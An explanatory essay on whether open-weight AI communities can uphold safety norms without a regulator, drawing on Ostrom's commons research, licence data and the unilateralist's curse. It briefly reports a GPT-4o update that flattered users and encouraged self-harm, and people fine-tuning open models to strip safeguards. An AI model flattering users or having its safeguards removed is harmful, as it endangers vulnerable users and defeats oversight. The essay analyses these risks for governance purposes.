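# Can open-weight AI communities sustain safety norms without a regulator?

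## Open-weight models, their hosts and their norms

An artificial intelligence model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns a request into text, an image or computer code. A company can keep a model closed by storing the file on its own machines and letting customers send requests over the internet. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models.

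The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and programming interfaces, to models published with their training data and code. Most developers who publish models release the weights but withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term than the common "open source". *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) recounts how Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to calling Meta's LLaMA 2 "open source" because Meta had limited the model's use.

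Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Published weights let universities, small firms and poorer countries build on work they could not have paid for, adapt a model to a minority language, or run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models spread power more widely and make safety research easier. A norm against releasing a model therefore does harm, much of it to legitimate users.

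### From developer to user

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, is a convenient example to trace because many people have built on it. At each step on its way to a user, someone can refuse something.

The developer has the most control, and has it before release, when it chooses the training data, decides which behaviour to train in or out, and can decline to publish. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) reports that the company filtered pornography and known child sexual abuse material out of the training data for its later FLUX.2 models. It then trained the models further to resist producing such material or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. An outside firm tested the models before each of five open releases, and the company reports that the extra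 training cut the weaknesses found by 77 to 98 percent. Black Forest Labs commissioned those tests, and they did not measure how well the models resist producing this material after someone alters them.

Developers of text models make similar choices. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model was at first available only through the company's own services, with the weights to follow by 4 November 2026.

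A hub is a site that hosts models for others to find and download. The largest is Hugging Face. Black Forest Labs published FLUX.1 dev there, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot's files were there too. Many makers of image models use another hub, Civitai. A hub's operator can refuse an upload or delete it later. It can also help a developer put conditions on access. For example, anyone who wants FLUX.1 dev from Hugging Face must log in, share contact details and accept the licence.

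The model comes with a model card, which describes how its makers built it, what it is for and where it fails, and a licence, which sets the legal terms. Black Forest Labs attached a use-restricted licence, which allows copying and alteration but forbids certain uses, including harassment, large-scale disinformation, the exploitation of minors and non-consensual nudity. Its model card applies these restrictions to "the model and its derivatives". Many developers attach no such list. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that permissive licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, made up over 60 percent of the licences reported. Black Forest Labs itself chose Apache 2.0 for the smallest models in the FLUX.2 family.

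Other people then change the model. FLUX.1 dev is a base model, the original from which altered versions are made. Training it further on new data produces a fine-tune. Someone who wants a particular face, style or subject can make an adapter (often called a LoRA), a small add-on file that changes what the base model produces. In October 2024, Black Forest Labs' model page listed 214 fine-tunes and 6,168 adapters. Altered versions can themselves be altered. Laufer and colleagues traced one IBM language model through five generations and 146 derivative models, many of them by developers with no tie to IBM.

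People can refuse to make a derivative of a model, and a hub can refuse to host one, but the model's original developer has less control. It can ask a site to take the derivative down, ban the maker from its own services, or sue over the licence. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it depends on Hugging Face and Civitai to moderate adapters intended for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

Applications and their users are at the end of the chain. Some companies run FLUX.1 dev on their own servers and take requests from customers, so they can filter requests and close accounts. The licence obliges them to use filters or human review, and on the card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, a version of the same model, the developer reserves the right to approach "known deployers" at random to check that they do. A person who runs the model at home through a desktop program is not a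 known deployer, and nobody else sees their requests or pictures. Only the user can refuse to make a picture, apart from any resistance the developer trained into the model.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A downloaded model works without further contact with the developer or the hub. If Hugging Face deletes a model, the copies on other sites and on private disks remain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* nonetheless treats deletion as a significant barrier to casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. A determined person can still find the file if anyone has kept it. The provider of a closed model can correct a fault for all its customers at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies.

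The model's own safety behaviour does not close this gap, because further training can remove it.

### What a safety norm is

A safety norm is a shared expectation about what people should not release, host or do with a model, backed by others' reactions when someone violates it. Suppose a member of an image-making forum posts an adapter for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of an actress. If other members report it, criticise the poster or stop dealing with him, the forum has a norm against such adapters. Disapproval that members express only in private or to a researcher does not amount to a norm if they download the adapter anyway.

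A law is different because a state makes it and enforces it through courts and police. A licence term is a condition that a model's owner attaches to its use, and it is usually up to the owner to pursue a breach. A site's rules bind its users, and the operator enforces them by removing material and closing accounts. The adapter in the example might break a law, its base model's licence and the hub's rules, and also offend other users.

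Licences show that written terms can also differ from the norms people follow. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a parent model and its fine-tuned child, and found that the child had a different licence in about 15 percent of cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on an altered version to include the agreement, and it restricts sexually explicit uses. Yet when a descendant of Gemma carried a new licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Their data are labels on model pages, so some of these changes may be careless, and a changed label does not show that anyone misused the model. But if people felt bound to pass restrictions on, changes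 to permissive licences should be less common.

The presence of a model card is weak evidence of a documentation norm, because software can now supply the card whatever its maker thinks others expect. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 percent of all models and for nearly every model with a recorded parent or child. However, the child's card is on average about half as long as the parent's, and around 30 percent of derivative models have cards with wording that points to automatic generation.

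Central enforcement means enforcement by one authority that can bind everyone, usually a state regulator. A hub has that kind of power only on its own site. Hugging Face can remove a model for all its users without a vote or the developer's consent, but it cannot control what Civitai hosts or what people keep on their laptops. Communities without a regulator may therefore still have someone in charge of each site, even though nobody has authority over all of them.

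The norms at issue fall into three kinds, which follow the path of the model:

- Release norms concern what developers publish, and what testing and filtering they do beforehand. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data is the sort of conduct such a norm would call for, although one company's choice does not establish that others expect it.
- Hosting norms concern what hubs accept, label, restrict or delete.
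- Reporting norms concern users: whether they flag a harmful model, refuse to build on it, or look away.

### The size of the ecosystem and the gap to closed models

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced in September 2026 that his company had agreed to buy the hub, which he said had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. That was up from the 13 million users and just over 2 million public models that Hugging Face (2026) had reported for 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 113,000 derivatives.

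Use is much more concentrated than these totals suggest. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. A hub that closely monitored only those 200 would cover about half of downloads but almost none of its models. Large companies also have less control over what people run than they once did. Hugging Face estimates that industry's share of development fell from around 70 percent before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, and that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 to 39 percent. Many of these developers compress or adapt a base model and redistribute it.

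The word "community" overstates how connected some open-weight developers are. Osborne and colleagues mapped who worked together on Hugging Face's models and found that 89 percent of developers had no collaborators there. The rest formed a small, busy core with a looser periphery. The data are more than two years old and record only joint work on model files, so they miss conversations on forums and chat servers, where developers probably exchange much of their praise and blame. Even so, a norm that depends on other people's reactions has less influence on developers who work alone. Hugging Face describes overlapping groups, each formed around a language, a field or a problem, and norms may well differ between them.

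The strength of the models matters as much as their number. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests of ability, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

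Both figures compare published models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A general index also does not measure any particular danger. Still, when the makers of closed models put a risky ability behind safeguards, they may have only a few months before someone can publish a model of similar general strength for anyone to alter. The outcome then depends on the developers who could publish it, the hubs that could host it and the people who could download it.

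People disagree about whether norms can keep open-weight models safe without central enforcement. Some think these communities can govern themselves, much as the fishers and farmers studied by the political economist Elinor Ostrom managed shared fisheries and irrigation canals. Others think communities can't control released weights, because a single person who ignores the norm can make a model permanently available to everyone. An intermediate view is that a few large hubs and developers can uphold the norms well enough, because most people get their models from them.

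## The case that communities can govern themselves

The belief that open-weight communities can police themselves draws on an older dispute about shared land. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps everything he earns from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. The animal also wears down the grass, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else, until they have ruined the pasture.

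Hardin thought pollution followed the same logic, except that people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. This version is closer to the problem with open models. Someone who uploads an adapter for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) gets the attention or the money. The people in the pictures suffer most of the harm, and other developers share the damage to open models' reputation.

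Hardin's remedies were private ownership and, where nobody can fence the resource, coercive laws or taxes. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and did not insist that it come from distant officials.

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, described shared forests, meadows and irrigation canals whose users had agreed to enforce limits on one another and had done so for centuries. Hardin's pasture was open access, so anyone could take as much as they liked. In a governed commons, a defined group makes rules about who may use the resource, when and how much. The forests and canals were still common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and are partly depleted by each use, so their users were tempted to take too much, as Hardin's herdsmen were. They restrained themselves with their own rules, which they enforced from day to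 day without help from an outside authority.

In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin accepted that some English common pastures had escaped ruin because custom limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. He narrowed his prediction to an "unmanaged commons".

### Guards and fines on the Spanish canals

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared the water of the Turia River since the Middle Ages. In 1435, 84 of them met in a monastery to approve written rules for two of the canals. When water is low, as it usually is, the farms along a canal take turns drawing it, from the head to the tail. Each farmer opens his gate when the water reaches him and takes what he needs, provided he wastes none. If he is not ready, he waits for the next round. A farmer with wilting crops therefore has good reason to open his gate out of turn.

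The rotation makes this kind of cheating easy to see. The next farmer in line waits by the canal and notices if the farmer before him takes too long, and the farmer taking his turn notices if the next one starts early. Paid guards also patrol the canals under an elected official called a syndic, who is chosen by the farmers and must himself farm land on the canal. On Thursday mornings the syndics hold a water court outside Valencia's cathedral. There are no lawyers, and other farmers look on. The court decides at once, and the syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision.

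Nearby Castellón had a similar system, and its surviving books of fines list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42 percent of the offences involved taking water illegally, and the others included flooding a road or wasting water. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water. The roughly 200 thefts recorded each year were therefore 0.8 percent of 25,000 chances. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true number was four times as high, the rate would be only about 3 percent.

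The rules allowed heavy fines, but offenders usually paid a few pennies, depending on how serious the offence was and probably on what they could afford. The accuser kept a third as a small reward for reporting. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once. Ostrom thinks the low fines helped, because a farmer who had stolen water in desperation suffered some humiliation but had little reason to resent the guards or the rules.

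In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom also describes, penalties could rise much further. Mounted "detectives" patrolled the shared land in pairs, and for a minor offence they demanded cash and saké, which they kept. The village confiscated the offender's harvest, and he had to pay a fine to get back his tools and horse. In the worst cases the other villagers shunned or banished him. One detective found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day because they thought the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. As a penalty, they had to make a donation to the village school.

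Ostrom picked these cases because they had lasted. She wrote that they demonstrate the feasibility of self-government "but obviously not the likelihood".

### Why a member would comply

A simple condition explains how such a system can work without a state. A member gains g from breaking a rule. With probability p someone detects the breach, and the member then loses something worth S. A person who cares only about gains and losses will comply if

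g ≤ p × S.

Suppose a developer's good standing on a hub is worth 10 to her in each period, in followers, downloads and help from other members. She values a benefit in the next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now, which means that her discount factor is 0.9. If the community excludes her permanently from the next period on, she loses

S = 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

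If the chance of detection is 0.5, her expected loss is 45, so a breach would have to be worth more than four periods of good standing to tempt her.

Now suppose she can open a new account and restore her standing for 5. S falls from 90 to 5, and the expected loss falls from 45 to 2.5. Better detection hardly helps, because she would lose only 5 even if the community caught every breach. Impatience also weakens the threat. If her discount factor is 0.5 and she can't open a new account, S is only 10 and the expected loss is 5.

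The farmers of Castellón could not start again under a new identity, as a user of an online hub can. They lived beside the same neighbours all their lives and expected their grandchildren to inherit the land, so they had much more to lose than a few pennies in fines. But a group cannot take away more than membership is worth. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), compares the income a member can earn by staying in a group, even after paying a fine, with the best income available outside it. It adds that a threat to expel someone may not be credible if the group would be worse off without that person. A hub that depends on a popular uploader for much of its traffic has this problem.

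Detecting violations takes work, and it is not obvious who would do it. Punishing an offender takes time and loses the punisher goodwill, while the benefit goes to everyone. Ostrom did not think reputation and shared norms were enough to solve this, since the farmers and villagers still paid for guards and all of her lasting cases had some form of monitoring and punishment. In her account, people monitor partly because good rules make it easy, as the water rotation does, and because groups reward those who do it. Monitoring also lets a farmer see whether his neighbours are complying, which matters to him because he is willing to follow the rules if most others do but does not want to be the only one. Ostrom calls this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, most of whom pay willingly as long as they believe that others pay too and that cheats risk punishment.

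Norms of this kind can survive widespread cheating. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the forest rules, and witnesses kept quiet because they thought the hardship would pass. The villagers still took less than they could have, and the forest survived. In the village of Shiwa, a single broken dike during a drought could have done so much damage that all the adult men patrolled every night until the drought ended. Critics of self-government argue that a dangerous set of weights is always more like the dike, because a single violation could do great damage.

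For ordinary misuse, an open-weight community has some advantages over a village. Everyone can see uploads to a public hub, many derivatives are labeled with the model they came from, and any member can download a file and test it. This should make p fairly high for public uploads, with little effort. Established developers also have a lot to lose, since downloads are concentrated on a few popular models. The condition is much harder to meet for an anonymous newcomer with no followers, or for someone who shares files privately.

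Open-weight communities also differ from the canals in who is harmed. When a farmer in Castellón stole water, the victim was often the next farmer in line, who was standing there watching. The victim of an NCII adapter is usually outside the community and may not know the adapter exists, so members have to watch on behalf of strangers and gain less from doing so.

### The eight design principles

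Rules differed greatly from one commons to another, and Ostrom concluded that no particular rule explained why some lasted. She looked instead for features the lasting ones shared and found eight, which she called design principles. She described the list as "still quite speculative" and did not claim that all eight were necessary.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) later tested it in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 cases of communities managing a shared resource, mostly forests, fisheries or irrigation systems. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and the community managed its resource well, or if the principle was absent and the community failed. The table gives the number of supporting cases for each contrary case, along with what each principle could mean for open-weight models.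 Cox and colleagues split three of the principles into two parts each.

| Principle | In lasting commons | For open-weight models | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends. | A hub knows who may upload and download, and which models and derivatives its rules cover. | Users: 5.3; resource: 2.2 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the place, and people's contributions match their benefits. | Adapters depicting real people face stricter rules than translation models, and companies that profit from a base model help pay for testing and moderation. | Local fit: 5.0; fair contributions: 10.0 |
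| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them. | Developers and users have a say in a hub's rules, and so do people whom its models could harm. | 2.8 |
| Monitoring | Monitors check the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to them. | Members test new uploads, and moderators account to members for what they remove or leave up. | Monitors present: 3.8; monitors accountable: 11.7 |
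| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with repeated or graver breaches. | A missing warning label brings a reminder, and repeated breaches cost the uploader the account. | 2.3 |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally. | A developer can appeal against a removal to someone other than the moderator who ordered it. | 3.2 |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. | Authorities let hubs and developers set rules stricter than the law. | 2.2 |
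| Nested enterprises | Small groups handle local matters within larger ones. | Forums handle their own disputes, hubs set site-wide rules, and a joint body warns all hubs about banned files. | 2.0 |

Clear boundaries seem the hardest of these to provide, because anyone can download an open model. Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021) faced a similar difficulty with shared data. In *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance*, they suggest that a community can draw its boundary with a clear purpose, a set of values and an understanding of whom it works with and for. This would help a forum decide who belongs there and what to host, but it would not stop outsiders from using model files they already have.

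The principle on recognition shows that the state had some role in these commons. Spain's irrigation communities operate within local, regional and national government, even though farmers enforce the water rules. Cox and colleagues describe irrigation communities in New Mexico that still share water under agreements they reached in territorial courts more than a century ago. The evidence therefore supports doing without a regulator in daily enforcement more strongly than it supports doing without courts or law altogether.

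### How well the principles have held up

All eight principles had at least twice as many supporting cases as contrary ones. Having monitors who answer to the users had the strongest support. Twenty-seven of the 28 communities with such monitors succeeded, and eight of the ten without them failed. Fair contributions came next, though that result rests on only 22 cases. Graduated sanctions had weaker support, with 13 of the 20 communities that used them succeeding, compared with 4 of the 16 that did not. Nested enterprises had the weakest support and were the only principle whose result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

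A comparison of two forests in Nepal illustrates why accountability matters. In one, local users hired the guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people had begun to take too much timber by the end of the study. The municipality there had also banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, and few people complied. Supporters of self-government can cite this as a warning about central enforcement, since an outside authority may write rules that users consider unreasonable. For open models, the comparison suggests focusing more on whom a hub's moderators answer to than on how finely it grades its penalties.

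In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Baggio, Barnett and colleagues recoded 69 of the same cases using a stricter definition of success that also required an absence of conflict and mistrust. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, counting the divided ones separately, while failed communities had 4.3. Every community with ten or eleven succeeded. Baggio and colleagues conclude that a single principle reveals very little and that success depends on combinations. A hub that had only an excellent appeals process would therefore probably not do well.

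They also found that the combination depends on whether the resource moves. Clear rules about who belongs matter most for resources that move around, like tuna, while monitoring matters more for those that stay put, like forests. Model files move even more easily than tuna, so if the pattern carries over, open-weight communities most need clear membership rules, which are also the rules they find hardest to set.

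These results are correlations, and some of the causes may run the other way. One study of 95 community forests in India found that forests were in worse condition where villages had hired guards, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Case reports are also patchy, and Baggio and colleagues had complete information for only 27 of their 69 cases. Some critics reject some of the principles. Frances Cleaver, who studied water management in western Zimbabwe, found that villagers preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement and thought imposing sanctions was less useful. Many of the fiercest critics, however, argue from theory. On a five-point scale of support for the principles, the theoretical works that Cox and colleagues reviewed averaged 2.33, compared with 3.73 for the whole set of studies.

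Almost all of this evidence comes from natural resources. *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* extends the principles to other kinds of groups. But according to Sustaining the Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons*, nobody knows how far the principles apply to electronic resources, which people can reuse without limit.

### From pastures to knowledge and AI models

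Unlike grazing a pasture, copying a model takes nothing away from anyone else who has it, so it is not obvious what an open-weight community has to protect. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, nevertheless argued that people can govern knowledge as a commons. Copying does not use up knowledge, but storing, checking and organising it takes limited labour and equipment. Early internet users had already run into congestion, free riding and a kind of pollution. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the comparison but insists that knowledge commons also differ fundamentally from traditional ones.

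A model hub's scarce resources include storage, moderators' time and users' confidence that downloads are correctly labelled. Large numbers of careless or malicious uploads deplete these much as too many cattle deplete a shared pasture. The freedom to publish models may also be scarce, if a few scandals would be enough to bring new legal restrictions on everyone. This gives developers a self-interested reason to care about what others release. The usual example of a knowledge commons that works is open-source software, which communities of volunteers and companies have maintained for decades.

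Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies this reasoning to everything that goes into AI. He distinguishes five kinds of shareable resource: data, computing power, models, energy, and knowledge and evaluation (tests, documentation standards and common software). He then assesses how far existing institutions satisfy each of Ostrom's principles for each kind of resource. This produces a grid of 40 cells, in which he places ten types of institution, such as data cooperatives, public computing centres and groups that build open-weight models together.

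Garrido-Merchán argues that open weights alone do not make a commons. A company can publish a model and still control the data, the computing power and every decision about the next version, so people outside the company can use the model but have no part in governing it. For example, the thousands of people who made adapters for FLUX.1 dev had no say in its training data or licence.

Garrido-Merchán's main example of a model commons is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an open scientific collaboration, built it on a publicly funded supercomputer and released it under a licence that restricts how it can be used. Garrido-Merchán rates this arrangement as strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring. He expects projects like BLOOM, which share several resources, to last longer than projects that share only one, because a company can regain control through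 whatever a project doesn't share.

The ratings are his own reading of the literature, and he calls the grid a map and "not a measurement". He is also more concerned with concentrated power than with misuse. A model commons is not necessarily safe, because a collaboration could share its data, computers and decisions and still release a dangerous model. But it would have a group of people able to make safety rules together and change them when they fail, which a one-sided release by a company does not create.

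Graduated sanctions are the least developed of the eight principles in his survey. Most existing arrangements can only exclude an offender, and have no equivalent of Castellón's small fines for a first lapse. Exclusion is a weak threat wherever offenders can easily open a new account.

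## The case that released weights defeat community control

A sceptic can accept Ostrom's findings on canals and forests and still doubt that they apply to model weights. Ostrom limited her study to scarce, renewable resources, each within a single country, and to groups of 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on them for income. She excluded cases where users could do major harm to outsiders. Hugging Face has about 18 million users, and its files are not scarce.

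The sceptical argument has four premises. Copying a model uses nothing up, so its users have no shared stock to protect. Most of the people harmed are outside the community. Once a model is released, nobody can stop others from using it. And a single defector can undo everyone else's restraint.

### Copying a model uses nothing up

*The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) notes that overuse can make a fish population collapse. A fisher who accepts a catch limit is therefore protecting his own future catch. When one user misuses FLUX.1 dev, the others still have the model, so they have less reason than fishers to pay people to police its use.

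Open-weight communities could lose the freedom to share models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that "one misuse could end openness altogether". The blogger Scott Alexander predicts in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that after the first serious attack with an open model, the government will panic and ban them all.

Developers seem to recognise this shared interest. In July 2026, as the Trump administration considered action against open models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The blog post *Responsibility follows control* later reported more than 230 signatories.

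But the signatories gave up little by asking the government to show restraint. They would have to give up more to restrain one another. Political tolerance is also hard to manage as a shared stock. Fishers can see their catches shrink and tighten the limits in time, but developers may not know how close they are to a ban until it arrives.

### The victims are mostly outsiders

The cases Ostrom excluded include "all asymmetrical pollution problems", in which one group causes the damage and another suffers it. Non-consensual intimate imagery fits this description, as do synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making the latter, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

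A farmer waiting for his water on a Spanish canal could report a theft and treat the thief coldly afterwards, so thieves were more likely to be caught and suffered more when they were. A person depicted in an adapter made to generate non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can rarely do either, and the uploader does not need her goodwill.

Some professional communities have nevertheless restrained themselves to protect outsiders. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recall that American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. Later, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group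 of scientific journals began screening papers for dangerous information, though no law required it.

These precedents show that a community can protect outsiders, but the microbiologists and editors were publicly known and had careers and colleagues, so they had much more to lose than an anonymous uploader does. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that if three actors could do something that affects millions, it may be wrong for those three alone to decide. By that reasoning, potential victims should have a say in a hub's rules.

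### Nobody can be shut out after release

Ostrom describes an inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, whose rules depended on clear boundaries around both the group and the fishing ground. Each September the roughly 100 local fishers listed everyone with a licence, named every usable fishing spot and drew lots for the spots. Each boat then moved one spot along every day. A fisher who turned up at a good spot out of turn would meet the person entitled to it. The fishers settled their few disputes in the coffeehouse.

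Anyone who obtains published weights can use them, and the resource keeps changing as people make fine-tunes and adapters. Casper and colleagues discuss two OpenAI models that show how releasing weights limits a developer's control. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

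A licence is a poor substitute for restricting access to a model's weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes.

A community can still set limits before release. For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a closed environment without taking a copy. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which reduces the need to restrict access. But a model that only approved researchers can download is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, and one of them could leak it.

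Weak boundaries alone do not rule out self-government. A hub can still make a model harder to find after release, and Ostrom never claimed that a community needs all eight of her principles. How much weak boundaries matter depends on whether harm requires many people with easy access or only one person with a copy.

### One defector can be enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting. He reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin's rabbits began to breed.

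Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each person estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, the group should do nothing, but the action happens if even one person's estimate is positive, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

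For example, if V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with twenty, even though nobody in the model is selfish or reckless. The problem is worse when the action can't be undone, as is the case with releasing weights.

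The same reasoning gives a simple formula for open models. If each of n developers releases a dangerous model with probability q, each holds back with probability 1 − q. If their decisions are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one release is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

In the table, q is a probability for one year. If q stays the same from year to year, the average wait for the first release is 1/P years.

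| Developers able to release | Chance that each releases | Chance of at least one release | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% | 1.0 year |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 20 years |

Even a strong norm that cuts each developer's chance of defecting by four-fifths leaves a release more likely than not among 100 developers. To get the combined chance below 5 percent, each developer's chance of releasing would have to be about 1 in 2,000. Castellón's low rate of cheating would not have protected a canal that a single theft could destroy.

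The result depends heavily on n. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so the rows with five developers may be more realistic for new base models. Far more people can alter a published model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A norm against publishing a dangerous base model therefore has a much better chance of holding than a norm against removing a model's safeguards.

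But even a small group of developers may disagree. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but Anthropic had no way to make DeepSeek equally cautious.

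### Why a weak link can encourage effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied a related problem in the supply of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Economists usually assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered goods for which the smallest contribution sets the total:

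X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The least careful developer largely determines how safe everyone is from a catastrophic release, so extra care by other developers adds little.

This helps the sceptic less than it might seem to, because Hirshleifer found that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. When contributions add up, each person can hope that others will do the work. Nobody can make up for a missing contribution to a weakest-link good, so shirkers hurt themselves too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed the pattern in experiments. The dike patrols in the Japanese village of Shiwa also fit it.

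The men of Shiwa knew that a broken dike could ruin them, but a developer who sincerely believes that a model is harmless does not think of himself as the weak link. Knowing that a failure could cause harm also does not deter someone who wants to cause it. The weakest-link result therefore gives communities more hope of controlling careless members than mistaken or malicious ones.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

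Developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all 100 always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 5 percent, compared with 99.4 percent if they chose independently. Norms can move a group closer to making the same choice. The microbiologists of 1974 made one decision together, so they did not have to rely on dozens of separate judgements.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to that from existing models and technologies. This test is sensible for a single decision, but after one developer publishes a dangerous model, a second can argue that a similar release adds little. The first release therefore weakens every other developer's reason to hold back.

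The formula also gives every developer the same q. If 99 developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of releasing and one has a 50 percent chance, the chance of at least one release is about 55 percent, almost all of it due to that one developer. Making the other 99 more careful would reduce it very little.

Developers who understand the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it without a regulator. A developer about to release a model that comparable developers have held back should ask whether the others noticed something he missed. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people are able to act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four are, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the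 curse as a problem for naive decision-makers, not for everyone who can act alone.

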